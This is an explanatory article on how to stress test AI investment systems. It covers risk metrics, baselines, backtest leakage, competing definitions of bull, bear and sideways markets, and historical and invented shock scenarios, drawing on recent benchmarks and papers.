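# Stress testing AI-driven investment decisions in bull, bear and sideways markets

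## What is tested and how results are measured

Stress testing AI-driven investment decisions means checking how a system that picks trades or portfolio weights would behave in markets unlike the one that produced its track record. An evaluator usually starts from a good result, such as a 15% gain last year, and has to work out whether the system would still act acceptably if prices fell by a third or stayed flat for eighteen months. Nearly every portfolio that holds shares loses money in a crash, so acceptable behavior depends on how much the system loses and whether the owner can bear the loss, rather than on whether it makes a profit.

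An AI investor is any system in which a model chooses the trades or the weights (the share of the money in each asset). Some are language model agents, which are programs built around a general text model. They take prices, headlines and written instructions as input and return a market view and a list of weights. Others are numerical models, such as a neural network trained on years of price data to learn which weights would have been profitable. Fixed rules, such as "keep 60% in shares", don't learn and always give the same answer for the same data, so they are mostly used as baselines.

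The developer of a numerical model can leave 2020 out of the training data and then test the model on that year. A bank that rents a language model can't do that, because the model was probably trained on years of commentary about the Covid crash. Language models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs.

### One decision cycle

Suppose an AI investor manages $100,000, with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. At the end of the month, it receives data showing that shares fell 4% and inflation was higher than forecast. It forms a market view that growth is slowing but inflation is not, and turns this view into signals, or directions for each asset, such as holding fewer shares and more cash. Then it sets weights, perhaps 50% shares, 35% bonds and 15% cash, and places orders to sell $10,000 of shares and $5,000 of bonds to reach them. It then monitors the portfolio,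 comparing losses and risk with the owner's limits until the next decision, when the cycle starts again from the new portfolio.

*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) is a benchmark built around almost exactly this cycle. Its data cover 183 market series in six asset classes, including shares, bonds and cryptocurrency, from 2015 to 2025. The language model produces the view, the signals and the weights. A simulator then carries out the trades at fixed costs and computes the risk, using the same rules for every model.

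Splitting the decision cycle into stages lets an evaluator see where a decision went wrong, which the final return can't show. Zhao and colleagues scored each stage from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, then replaced a model's market view with the reference view and reran the later stages. The signal score rose by 0.626. Part of that gain is mechanical because the reference view and the reference signals come from the same rule about past returns. The score for the portfolio weights rose by only 0.017 on average and fell in 40 of 110 episodes.

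Exam questions are a poor substitute for running the whole cycle. The same benchmark includes a written exam. Six of ten models scored perfectly at splitting money between assets when the question included the statistics, but none scored above 0.520 at predicting returns. In the decision test for a balanced investor, one of the two models tied for the highest exam average came last, and the model with the lowest exam average came fourth.

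### Who uses these systems

At the end of 2026, users range from large banks to people with a phone app, and they differ widely in how much freedom they give the software. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that agents at UBS can execute trades and money transfers once a human adviser approves them. Morgan Stanley says its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. JPMorgan's strategists have built eight agents to move money between asset classes, but have so far run them only on historical data.

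The deputy chief investment officer of Acadian, an asset manager, described AI-driven trade execution under human oversight in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026). Andrew Ang, a Columbia professor who spent a decade at BlackRock, has gone further on paper by designing a system in which roughly 50 agents divide the work of long-term asset allocation (*Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents*).

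Retail customers may have the most direct access. Robinhood (2026), the US brokerage, reported in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts in which their own AI agents can trade. It also announced agents inside its app, which can use only the money in a separate account and must ask for approval of each trade unless the customer turns that off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would get these agents that week, but Robinhood said only that they were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. Roberts also wrote that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood counted uses of its tools, which presumably include price lookups.

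Some scepticism about AI adoption is reasonable. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) points out that claims of adoption come without a clear definition, and the human traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) think software won't replace them soon.

### Return, volatility and drawdown

Take an invented portfolio worth 100 at the start, then 120, 90 and 110 at the ends of the next three quarters.

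Its return is 10%, the change in value divided by the starting value. The quarterly returns are +20%, −25% and +22.2%, which average 5.7%. That average overstates the growth because gains and losses multiply rather than add. Steady growth of 3.2% a quarter would also have ended at 110.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, or roughly how far a typical period's return is from the average. Here it is 26.6% a quarter. Evaluators annualise it by multiplying by the square root of the number of periods in a year. For quarterly returns the multiplier is 2, which gives about 53% a year. This is very high, since a broad share index usually has an annual volatility between 10% and 25%.

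Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier peak, as a percentage of that peak. If a portfolio starts at 100, rises to 120, falls to 90 and ends at 110, its maximum drawdown is 30/120, or 25%, regardless of the starting value. An investor who saw only the 10% overall gain wouldn't know about this fall, since a portfolio that went 100, 103, 107, 110 would show the same gain with no drawdown.

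Drawdown depends on the order of returns, but volatility does not. Two gains of 10% and two losses of 10% turn 100 into 98.01 in any order, with the same volatility. If gains and losses alternate, starting with a gain, the maximum drawdown is 10.9%. If both losses come first, it is 19%. Measured drawdown also depends on how often the portfolio is valued. If the invented portfolio had fallen to 80 in the middle of a quarter, daily prices would show a drawdown of 33% where quarterly prices show 25%, so drawdowns from daily and monthly data aren't comparable.

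### Sharpe ratio, value at risk and turnover

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above the risk-free rate (what cash or short-term government debt pays) by volatility, so a higher ratio means more excess return per unit of volatility. With a risk-free rate of 1% a quarter, the invented portfolio's average excess return is 4.7% and its volatility is 26.6%. Its Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.18 a quarter, or about 0.36 annualised.

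The Sharpe ratio is least reliable when returns are poor, which is when it matters most in a stress test. Once returns fall below the risk-free rate, the numerator is negative, so more volatility brings the ratio closer to zero and makes it look better. Zhao and colleagues warn about this, and their results include an example. In 2024 a minimum-variance portfolio lost 0.82% and had a Sharpe ratio of −3.761. Another portfolio, which used the Black–Litterman method to blend past returns with simple forecasts, lost 3.51% and had a ratio of −0.929. The second portfolio has a much better Sharpe ratio, although it lost more than four times as much and had a drawdown of 9.62%, compared with 1.15% for the first.

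Value at risk is a loss threshold for a stated period and probability. If the one-day 95% value at risk is 2%, the portfolio should lose more than 2% on about one day in twenty. The simplest estimate sorts past daily returns and finds the loss exceeded on 5% of days, which is about ten days in a 200-day history. Value at risk doesn't measure how far losses go past the threshold, so two portfolios can share a value at risk of 2% even if one lost 3% on its worst day and the other lost 20%. If the 200 days were calm, the estimate will be low because of the period sampled, not the portfolio.

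Turnover measures how much a system trades. It is usually calculated as half the sum of the absolute changes in portfolio weights. In the decision cycle above, shares fell by 10 points, bonds fell by 5 and cash rose by 15, so turnover was 15%. Higher turnover means higher trading costs. A system that replaces its whole portfolio every month and pays 0.1% on each sale and each purchase loses about 2.4% a year to these costs, enough to eliminate many advantages measured before costs.

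### Exposure and alpha

Exposure, or beta, is how strongly a portfolio moves with the market or with a style such as growth stocks. A portfolio with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%, and to fall by as much when the market falls 1%. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a line through past returns:

portfolio return above cash = alpha + beta × market return above cash + noise

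Alpha is the part of a portfolio's return above cash that its exposure doesn't explain. If the market beats cash by 20% and a portfolio with a beta of 1.5 beats cash by 32%, exposure explains 30 points and alpha is the other 2. Alpha can be read as a sign of skill only if the equation includes the right exposures. A system that just buys a lot of technology shares can show a large alpha against the whole market and none against a technology index.

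### Baselines

A result is hard to judge on its own. A 13% gain is excellent in a year when shares fell but poor in a year when they rose 25%. A baseline provides a comparison by showing what a simple strategy would have earned from the same assets over the same dates, after the same costs.

The equal-weight portfolio puts the same share of money in every asset and needs no forecast. A 60/40 portfolio holds 60% shares and 40% bonds, and needs regular rebalancing to keep that split. If shares gain 20% while bonds stay flat, the split becomes about 64/36. Buy and hold means buying once and letting the weights drift, so comparing a strategy with it shows whether the strategy's later trading added anything. Trend following holds an asset after its price has risen and moves to cash after the price has fallen.

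Trend following is a useful baseline because it fails in different market conditions from the other baselines. If quarterly prices run 100, 120, 90, 110, a rule that starts in cash and looks back one quarter would buy at 120, sell at 90 and miss the recovery, losing 25% while buy and hold gained 10%. In a long, steady decline, the same rule would stay in cash and beat nearly every other strategy. An AI investor that beats buy and hold in a falling market may therefore be doing nothing more than following the trend.

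The 2024 results from Zhao and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can affect how a result is interpreted. One of the language models they tested was GLM-5.1, which in this example was given instructions for a balanced investor.

| Portfolio, 2024 | Return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 13.10% | 15.89% | 0.603 | 14.20% |
| Equal weight | 10.75% | 9.36% | 0.710 | 6.16% |
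| 60/40 | 9.56% | 9.42% | 0.592 | 5.98% |

The model had a good year in absolute terms. It earned 2.35 points more than the equal-weight portfolio, with a drawdown more than twice as deep and a lower Sharpe ratio. Some investors would accept that trade-off, but the result is weak evidence of skill.

### Backtests, and what one good year hides

Most of these numbers come from backtests, which replay past market data and have the system make each decision as if it were that date. To test a decision for 3 March 2020, the evaluator supplies only what was available by that date, records the portfolio weights, applies the prices that came next, subtracts costs and moves to the next date. A system that trades at a closing price it has already seen is using information it could not have had in time, so Zhao and colleagues execute trades at the next close. Their simulator leaves out the effect of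 the system's own orders on prices, which tends to be largest in a panic.

In a prominent recent example, JPMorgan tested eight AI agents that sorted markets into four types and shifted their allocations to match, over roughly two decades of data. All eight beat both a 60/40 portfolio and the bank's own rule-based model, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026). Almazora gives the best agent's margin over 60/40 as 0.7 percentage points a year, at lower volatility. The test covered a longer period and more baselines than many backtests do, but the strategists still described themselves as "wary" of handing allocation to an agent. 李 reports in *AI基金经理更厉害？* that they also warned against uncritical trust in in-sample results, meaning results on data that also shaped the system. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40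 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, adds that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated, which for a language model could mean remembering how the past turned out.

A backtest over a single good year can hide how much a system would lose in a falling market. For example, a system might borrow money to hold one and a half times the market. If the market rises 20% in a year with no fall deeper than 4%, the system gains about 30%, ignoring interest, and its drawdown is around 6%. Its Sharpe ratio equals the market's because borrowing scales return and volatility by the same factor. If the market falls 20% the next year, the system loses 30%. Over both years, the market is down 4% and the system is down 9%.

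An estimate of beta would have caught this case, but it would miss a system that earns 1% every month by selling other investors insurance against a crash. In a calm year, that system's beta is near zero and its alpha is about 12%, which looks like skill. If it then loses 30% in a crash month, the owner is left 21% below the starting point. No formula applied to the calm year would have revealed this risk, because that year's data contains no crash.

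Real systems show the same kind of gap. Zhao and colleagues ran ten models for a balanced investor. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest drawdown of the ten in the rising market of 2024 (6.56%) but the largest in a replay of the 2020 Covid crash (22.19%).

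## What counts as a bull, bear or sideways market

Comparing a model's results in rising markets and crashes requires deciding which periods count as which. 2024 and the Covid crash are easy to classify, but many other periods aren't. A market regime is a period in which a market behaves in one broad way. In everyday use, a bull market is a long rise, a bear market is a long fall (newspapers usually set the threshold at 20%) and a sideways market changes little overall. No authority sets the dates, and the choice of definition can move a whole year of results from one category to another.

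### Calendar-year returns

The simplest definition needs one number per year. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built FINSABER, a framework for backtesting language model agents on US shares over two decades. They take the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and compare its close on the first and last trading days of each calendar year:

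annual return = (last close − first close) / first close

The paper classifies a year as bull if the return is +20% or more, bear if it is −20% or less, and sideways otherwise. It calls the 20% threshold an industry convention, citing a *Wall Street Journal* column.

Li and colleagues illustrate only one bear year, 2008, and don't print a label for every year. Applying the rule to the index's closing levels from 2004 to 2023 gives four bull years (2013, 2019, 2021 and 2023), one bear year (2008) and fifteen sideways years, so FINSABER's bear-market evidence comes from 2008 alone.

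The index nearly had a second bear year in 2022, when it fell 19.95%, from 4,796.56 to 3,839.50. If it had closed three points lower on the last day, the fall would have passed 20%.

Li and colleagues show 2009 as sideways because the index rose 19.7% between its first and last closes of the year. Measured from the last close of 2008, as annual returns normally are, the gain was 23.5%, which would make 2009 a bull year. The index also moved far more than a drifting market would, falling 27% by 9 March and then rising 65% by the end of December.

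Calendar years can also split a fall in two. If an index drops 15% between July and December and another 15% by the next June, it has fallen 28% from its peak. If it then recovers, both years may still count as sideways.

### Peaks and troughs

Economists who date bull and bear markets usually ignore the calendar and look for turning points. Pagan and Sossounov (2003), in *A simple framework for analysing bull and bear markets*, gave the best-known procedure, which works on monthly prices:

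1. Mark each month whose price is the highest or lowest within eight months on either side.
2. If two peaks come in a row, keep the higher one. If two troughs come in a row, keep the lower one.
3. Drop turning points in the first and last six months of the data.
4. Drop full cycles (peak to peak or trough to trough) shorter than 16 months.
5. Drop bull or bear phases shorter than four months, unless the price moved by more than 20%.

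A bull market runs from a trough to the next peak, and a bear market runs from a peak to the next trough. There is no sideways category.

Lunde and Timmermann (2004), in *Duration Dependence in Stock Prices*, define bull and bear markets by the size of a price move rather than its length. In one of their settings, a bull market ends once the price is 15% below its highest point, and a bear market ends once the price is 20% above its lowest point. If an index rises from 100 to 120 and then falls to 102, which is 15% below 120, the method dates the start of a bear market to the peak at 120. If the index then falls to 90 and recovers to 108, the method dates the start of a bull market to the low at 90. The first start can be identified only when the index reaches 102, and the second only when it reaches 108.

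### Drawdown triggers and experts' dates

Zhao and colleagues label each asset class separately in PORTBENCH, a benchmark built around the full decision cycle. A crisis begins when prices are more than 15% below their peak of the past 252 trading days (about a year). The other labels depend on the moving averages of the price over the past 50 and 200 days. In the usual form of this rule, a market is bull while the 50-day average is above the 200-day average and bear while it is below. Periods that meet neither condition are sideways.

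The rule as described must be incomplete. One average is nearly always above the other, so a plain comparison would leave almost no sideways days, yet sideways markets make up more than 65% of every question type in PORTBENCH's exam. The full rule presumably has a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the averages or a recent crossing. Some assets also hit the 15% trigger much more often than others. Bitcoin can fall 15% from a peak several times in an ordinary year, while a broad bond index hardly ever does.

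Another option is to ask experts. *SHIJIANBENCH* (2026) tests chatbots that advise simulated investors in Chinese funds. Gong, Jiang and colleagues worked with experts to set a bear market from 19 February 2021 to 27 October 2022, a sideways ("range") market until 23 September 2024 and a bull market until 31 January 2026. They fixed these dates before evaluating any chatbot and used them only to sort the results, so nobody could move a boundary to make a model look better. However, the experts' judgment is harder to reproduce than a formula.

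The length of the period matters as much as the method. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted ten windows of about 43 trading days by the shape of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares. They describe 21 October to 13 December 2024 as near-flat because the index lost only 0.05%. Gong and colleagues count the same weeks as part of a 16-month bull market. Both labels are correct, because a rise that long can include two flat months.

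### The labels for 2020 and 2022

The definitions disagree most about the years that matter most for a stress test. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, reports the figures for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and pays dividends. SPY returned −18.6% in 2022 with a maximum drawdown of 24.5%, and +17.2% in 2020 with a maximum drawdown of 33.7%. Four of the definitions give these labels for SPY:

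| Definition | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year return beyond ±20% (Li and colleagues) | Sideways | Sideways |
| Turning points within eight months (Pagan and Sossounov) | Bull all year | Bear until the autumn low, then bull |
| 15% fall or 20% rise (Lunde and Timmermann) | Bear from February to March, then bull | Bear until the autumn low, then bull |
| 15% drawdown trigger (Zhao and colleagues) | Crisis from March | Crisis from May |

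Pagan and Sossounov's procedure misses the Covid crash. SPY peaked in February 2020 and reached a new high by August, so February wasn't the highest point within eight months and doesn't count as a peak. The exception for moves of over 20% doesn't help because it applies only to phases the first step has already found.

More seriously, the annual rule puts two of the three deepest falls since 2004, a bear market and a crash, in the sideways group with years like 2005 and 2011, when very little changed. An AI investor's poor "sideways" results under this rule could come from drifting markets or just from 2022. Wang's third period, a rally that had taken SPY up 12.1% by 11 November 2026, would also count as sideways.

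### Hidden Markov models

The rules above give each period a definite label, whereas a hidden Markov model gives a probability for each possible state. It assumes that the market is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, that each state has its own typical returns and volatility, and that a state tends to persist from one day to the next. The economist James Hamilton made the approach popular in 1989 with a model of US recessions and expansions.

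Suppose there are two states, bull and bear, and the model starts the day with a 10% chance of bear. Shares then fall 1.4%, and a move of that size is four times likelier in the bear state. The model multiplies each starting chance by how well the state explains the data, then rescales so that the chances add up to 100%:

bear: 0.10 × 4 = 0.40

bull: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90

chance of bear = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 31%

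The model then allows for a change of state before the next day. If a bear market has a 95% chance of lasting another day and a bull market has a 2% chance of turning into a bear market, the next day's starting chance of a bear market is 0.31 × 0.95 + 0.69 × 0.02, which is still about 31%. A second day with the same evidence raises that chance to 64%, enough to change the label to bear, and a third raises it to 86%.

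The factor of four comes from volatility. If daily returns follow a bell curve centered on zero, with an annual volatility of 9.4% in the bull state and 18.1% in the bear state, then a 1.4% move is four times as likely in the bear state. A rise of 1.4% is equally strong evidence of a bear market, so a detector that uses only volatility can't distinguish a sharp rally from a sharp fall.

Those two volatilities come from *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026), which trains a numerical model to follow investment limits that change with the regime. Its regime detector has a third state, crisis, with a volatility of 44.4%, and no sideways state. The detector avoids the rally problem by using eight daily measures, including share returns, drawdown, the correlation between shares and bonds, and the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. The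 fitted states have no names at first, so Yıldız and colleagues call the one with the highest average VIX "crisis" and, of the other two, the one with higher share returns "bull".

They also compared the states with a stress index that a US government office builds from 33 market variables. The index's median was −2.38 on bull days, −0.11 on bear days and +4.89 on crisis days. This is decent evidence that the detector measures market stress, although the VIX and credit conditions probably affect both the detector and the index.

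The trained model receives only the most likely label, not its probability, so a 51% chance of crisis can look the same to it as a 99% chance. The limits on shares also change abruptly. The portfolio must hold at least 40% in shares in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis, so a switch from bull to crisis forces a sale even when the detector gives the two labels nearly equal probabilities.

### Labels in hindsight and labels on the day

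A hidden Markov model can also use later data to revise its estimate for an earlier day. In the example above, the chance that the market was in the bear state on the first day was 31%, using data up to that day. Adding the next two days of data raises it to 83%. Both numbers are correct, but only the 31% was available to someone trading that day.

Hindsight labels are fine for sorting results after a test, as Li and colleagues and Gong and colleagues do, because the system under test never sees them. A label that guides decisions has to use only the data available on the day. Yıldız and colleagues meet this standard for their test period of 2021 to 2026, because they fitted their model on data up to 2020 and compute each day's label from data up to that day. Wang's agents also read a label at each weekly decision (risk-on, neutral, uncertain or risk-off), based on readings such as SPY's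 trend and the VIX at that close.

Confusing the two kinds of label can make a useless strategy look very profitable. Suppose a backtest gives an agent peak-to-trough labels for 2020, and the agent sells at the peak, when the bear label starts, and buys at the trough, when the bull label starts. With SPY's peak set at 100, it sells at 100, buys back at 66.3 and ends up with 51% more shares. If the agent instead learns of a bear market only when SPY is 20% below its peak, and of a bull market only when SPY is 20% above its low, it sells at 80, buys back at 79.6 and ends up with about half a percent more shares before costs.

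In the same comparison for 2022, the agent using the hindsight labels sells at 100, buys back at 75.5 and ends up with 32% more shares. Using the labels available on the day, it sells at 80, buys back at 90.6 and ends up with 12% fewer.

Waiting for certainty doesn't solve the problem either. Pagan and Sossounov discard turning points in the last six months of the data because later prices could overturn them. Kole and van Dijk considered that too long for an investor to wait, so they shortened the period to 13 weeks in the *Supplementary Material to "How to Identify and Forecast Bull and Bear Markets?"*. But 13 weeks is still almost three times as long as the Covid crash.

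A few hours of hindsight can make a losing trading rule look profitable in a backtest. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short (bets on a fall) after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade, because it traded at the 4 p.m. close on news that came out that evening. With the correct publication times and trades at the next open, it lost 0.067% per trade. A bull, bear or sideways label based on the whole day's or year's data can introduce the same kind of hindsight, over a longer period.

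Wang also describes a check that should catch such labels. It replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, reruns the backtest with the model's recorded replies and compares what the agent would have seen up to that day, which should not change. If the prompt for 20 February 2020 contains "bear market" because of what happened in March, replacing the March data will probably change the prompt. The check caught all 48 leaks that Wang planted when the chosen days were decision days, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when they were fixed points in the period.

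### Are regimes real?

Market regimes may be real states that have causes and persist for a while, or they may just be names people give to past periods, like "a wet summer".

There is a good case that "bull", "bear" and "sideways" are only names. Suppose each year's return is an independent draw from a bell curve with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 16%, which are roughly the S&P 500's figures for 2004 to 2023. This invented market has no regimes, but over twenty years Li and colleagues' rule would find, on average, 4.5 bull years, 0.8 bear years and 14.7 sideways years. The real index had four, one and fifteen. In a much more careful version of this exercise, Pagan and Sossounov ran their dating procedure on simulated prices. They found that a pure random walk, in which past moves don't help predict future ones, explained bull and bear markets about as well as more complex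 models did.

A hidden Markov model can't settle the question just by finding states. It returns as many as the researcher asks for.

Lunde and Timmermann, by contrast, reject the random walk for both bull and bear markets, after studying how a market phase's chance of ending changes with its age. *Duration Dependence in Stock Prices*, in its first version (2000), found that the longer a bull market has lasted, the less likely it is to end. The 2004 version found that a GARCH model, in which volatile days tend to follow volatile days, fits better than a random walk but still can't account for the very long bull markets in the data. The bell curve above has a similar problem with extremes, since it would produce a year as bad as 2008 only about once in 450 years.

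These findings conflict less than they seem to. A random walk can roughly reproduce the typical length and size of a bull market but not the longest ones. The evidence seems stronger for volatility regimes than for directional ones, because calm and turbulent periods do persist. So a regime label is probably more useful for deciding how much risk to take than for predicting whether prices will rise. For sorting test results, it doesn't matter much whether regimes are real, as long as the evaluator fixes the labels before seeing how the systems performed.

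### Slow declines and sharp crashes

The term "bear market" covers declines of very different speeds. In 2020, SPY lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, or about 1.8% a day. In 2022, it took more than nine months to fall 24.5%, or about 0.14% a day.

An AI investor that decides every fifth trading day, like Wang's agents, makes four or five decisions during the 2020 crash, and one that decides monthly makes one or two. The loss therefore depends mostly on what the system already held in February. How much it recovers then depends on whether it buys back in time, because a system that sells near the low and waits for the market to calm down will miss much of the rebound.

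A system that makes weekly decisions had about 39 of them in the 2022 decline, so slow reactions were much less of an excuse. The difficulty was false recoveries, such as when the S&P 500 rose about 17% between mid-June and mid-August and then fell to a new low in October. Buying after every dip works very well when a crash is followed by a quick rebound, but in 2022 a system that did this would have kept losing money. Bonds also fell, so they didn't provide their usual protection.

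A test that treats bear markets and crises as the same thing can reward the wrong advice. One type of question in PORTBENCH's exam asks the model to identify the regime and say how to change the portfolio. The reference answers for bear and crisis are the same except that a crisis calls for more commodities. Both call for more bonds, which would have lost money in 2022. The portfolio test separates the two regimes, which matters because most model portfolios had a better Sharpe ratio than the equal-weight portfolio in the 2020 window, but none did in 2022.

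### Why sideways markets get the least attention

Sideways markets are the most common kind in PORTBENCH's exam, but its four portfolio windows include none. They cover the volatile market of 2015–16, the Covid crash, the 2022 decline and the rise of 2024. Wang's three periods don't include a sideways market either.

Flat markets are rarely tested, partly because people run stress tests out of fear of large losses, and a flat market has no famous date or large loss to replay. Flat markets are also hard to define. Most rules treat "sideways" as whatever is left after the bull and bear periods, which is how 2009 and 2022 came to be classed as sideways. A small net change isn't enough to make a market sideways, because prices can fall sharply and recover within the window. The CSI 300 lost only 1.09% between 3 March and 9 May 2025, but Zhu and colleagues label that window "V-shape" and keep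 it apart from their four near-flat windows. Those four windows and the 23-month range market of Gong and colleagues are among the few deliberate tests of flat markets.

Neglecting sideways markets is a mistake, since they can cause large losses for an active system. If an index moves back and forth between 100 and 110, a trend-following system that buys each time it reaches 110 and sells each time it drops back to 100 loses 9.1% on each round trip. After three round trips the system is down 25%, slightly more than SPY's maximum drawdown in 2022, while an investor who bought at 100 and held would have broken even.

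## Stress scenarios from past crises and invented shocks

A stress scenario is a specific set of price moves, such as "shares fall 20% and corporate bonds fall 10%", which an evaluator takes from history or invents. To turn a market regime such as a bear market into a scenario, the evaluator has to specify how far prices move.

The term "stress test" covers two different exercises. In the first, the evaluator applies shocks to a fixed portfolio and computes the loss. In the second, the evaluator replays a path of prices and lets the system decide again at each step. An AI investor that looks safe in one exercise can look dangerous in the other.

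### Shocking a fixed portfolio

Suppose shares fall 20% and credit spreads widen by two percentage points. A credit spread is the extra yield that company bonds pay over government bonds, and spread duration is roughly the percentage a bond loses when its spread widens by one point. A 60/40 portfolio whose bonds are all corporate, with a spread duration of five years, loses about 16%:

shares: 60% × 20% = 12%

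bonds: 40% × 5 × 2% = 4%

The calculation assumes that the shares move exactly with the market, government bond yields do not change, no company defaults and nobody trades. It also leaves out interest payments and slightly overstates the bond loss, because duration is a straight-line approximation.

The assumption about government yields matters most. If investors rush to safety and those yields fall by one point, bonds equally sensitive to them lose 5% instead of 10%, and the portfolio loses 14%. If those yields rise by two points, the portfolio loses 20%.

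### Replaying a path

Now suppose the same fall takes two months. Shares go from 100 to 90 to 80, corporate bonds go from 100 to 95 to 90, and both are back at 100 after the third month. Three invented AI investors start with the same 60/40 portfolio:

| What the system does after month one | Fixed-portfolio test | Path, at the low | Path, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −16% | −16% | 0% |
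| Sells everything | −16% | −8% | −8% |
| Raises shares to 80% | −16% | −17% | +1% |

The fixed-portfolio test can't distinguish these systems because it leaves out what they do after prices start to move. Its result also applies only to one day's holdings. A system with 60% in shares today might hold 90% next month, so it makes sense to shock every portfolio it chose in its backtest and look at the worst result.

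The path test covers behavior on only one path. Its end date also affects the result, since the system that sold everything looks prudent in month two but costly by month three. A system that happened to hold mostly cash in February 2020 would pass a Covid replay without facing a hard decision, which is a reason to start every system from the same portfolio. Language models may also remember famous crises.

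Invented paths are harder to build for language models than for numerical models, which may need only prices. A language model agent that reads headlines also needs invented news that matches the prices, and unconvincing news could change its decisions.

### Twelve scenarios

*FinSkillBench*, a benchmark of investment tasks for language model agents by Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), includes a useful catalogue:

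| Scenario | Source | Period or main shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Covid shock | History | February–April 2020 |
| 2018 selloff | History | October–December 2018 |
| 2022 tightening | History | January–October 2022 |
| Rebound | History | 2023–24 |
| Rates up | Invented | Rates +2 points, shares −5%, credit spreads +0.5 points |
| Rates down | Invented | Rates −1 point, shares +2%, credit spreads −0.2 points |
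| Equity crash | Invented | Shares −20%, credit spreads +2 points |
| Credit crisis | Invented | Shares −10%, credit spreads +3 points |
| Correlation spike | Invented | Correlation rises to 0.8 |
| Sector rotation | Invented | Technology −15%, value shares +5% |
| Strong dollar | Invented | Dollar +10%, emerging-market shares −8% |
| Stagflation | Invented | Inflation +3%, GDP −2%, rates +1 point |

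Bek and colleagues call the first four scenarios "historical replays", but apply them to fixed portfolios, as they do the other eight. For each share, they multiply its exposure to each factor by that factor's shock, add the results and add an adjustment for the company's sector. The portfolio's gain or loss is the weighted sum of the shares' gains and losses. A share with a market exposure of 1.3 loses 26% when the market falls 20%. If its sector adjustment is −3%, it loses 29%, and at a 10% weight it lowers the portfolio's return by 2.9 percentage points.

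The method suits some scenarios better than others. The portfolios contain only US shares and the exposures are to six share-market factors, so a wider credit spread presumably affects the result only through the sector adjustments. A rise in correlation isn't a price move, so on its own it produces no loss under this formula. None of the twelve scenarios is a flat market, and a fixed-portfolio test would be of little use for one because the danger in a flat market comes from repeated trading.

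The "rates down" scenario also looks wrong. Bek and colleagues describe it as a flight to safety, yet shares rise and credit spreads narrow. Its adjustments take 15% off real estate and 10% off utilities, which look like the effects of a rate rise, since both sectors usually benefit from lower rates.

### How well agents compute the losses

In FinSkillBench's stress-testing task, an agent receives a portfolio and a scenario and must return the gain or loss, split by sector and factor. With the usual tolerance, the main number earns full marks if it is off by at most 0.1 percentage points and none if it is off by more than 3.1.

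Agents averaged 0.017 out of 1 without help and 0.027 when they wrote their own instructions first. With instructions and tested scripts written by people, they averaged 0.281. These averages cover eight models and exclude a ninth that scored zero on everything. Bek and colleagues describe two typical mistakes, which are confusing units, such as returning −16.7 where the answer is −0.167, and applying the headline shock directly while ignoring the portfolio's exposures.

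The first score is partly unfair to the models, because the agents without help had no risk calculator. In a second agent framework, with the same kind of help, the average across all risk-management tasks was 0.785, so the software around the model makes a large difference. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also now have stronger successors. Still, there is little reason to have a language model do this arithmetic when ordinary code gets it right every time. A high score would also show only that an agent can analyze risk, not that the portfolios it picks would survive.

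### Severe but plausible shocks

It is hard to choose a useful shock between a 2% fall in shares, which reveals almost nothing, and a 95% fall, which ruins nearly every portfolio that holds them. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) warns that handpicked scenarios can miss dangerous combinations or give too much weight to implausible ones.

The Federal Reserve has to make this choice every year for its tests of large banks. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* includes a severe case in which share prices fall about 58% in three quarters, the spread on BBB-rated company bonds (a middling credit rating) rises from 1 percentage point to 5.7, and unemployment reaches 10%. These share and spread moves would cause the 60/40 portfolio above to lose about 44%, before any gain from the scenario's fall in government yields.

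The 58% fall in share prices comes from a proposed formula, which the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments* explains. The formula starts at 50% and adds half of the previous year's rise in share prices, up to 10 percentage points. Shares had risen about 16%, which added 8 points. After a year of falling prices, the formula subtracts from the 50% instead. An evaluator of AI investors could use a similar formula, since it makes the test hardest after a rally, when a system's track record probably looks best.

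One commenter objected that the formula allows stock prices to fall 60%, well beyond the 2007–2009 crisis, and at more than twice the fastest pace on record. The Fed replied that scenarios can go beyond history, and put the falls in the recessions of 1973, 2001 and 2007–2009 at 46% to 48%. Those figures must miss the extremes, because the S&P 500's daily closes fell about 57% between October 2007 and March 2009. The objection to the size of the fall therefore seems weak. The objection to its speed is stronger, since the 57% fall took 17 months.

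A test for one AI investor can be more specific than a test for a whole banking system. *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios* (2026) uses a war in West Asia, climate damage and a bursting AI bubble, each aimed at a different weakness. If an AI investor has put half its money in technology shares, the AI bubble is a better test than a general crash.

Plausibility also applies to combinations of shocks. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, define a region of plausible market moves and search it for the one that hurts the portfolio most. If a scenario fixes only some of the moves, they set the others to their expected values given the ones that are fixed. When returns follow a bell curve and average zero, the rule for shares and bonds is:

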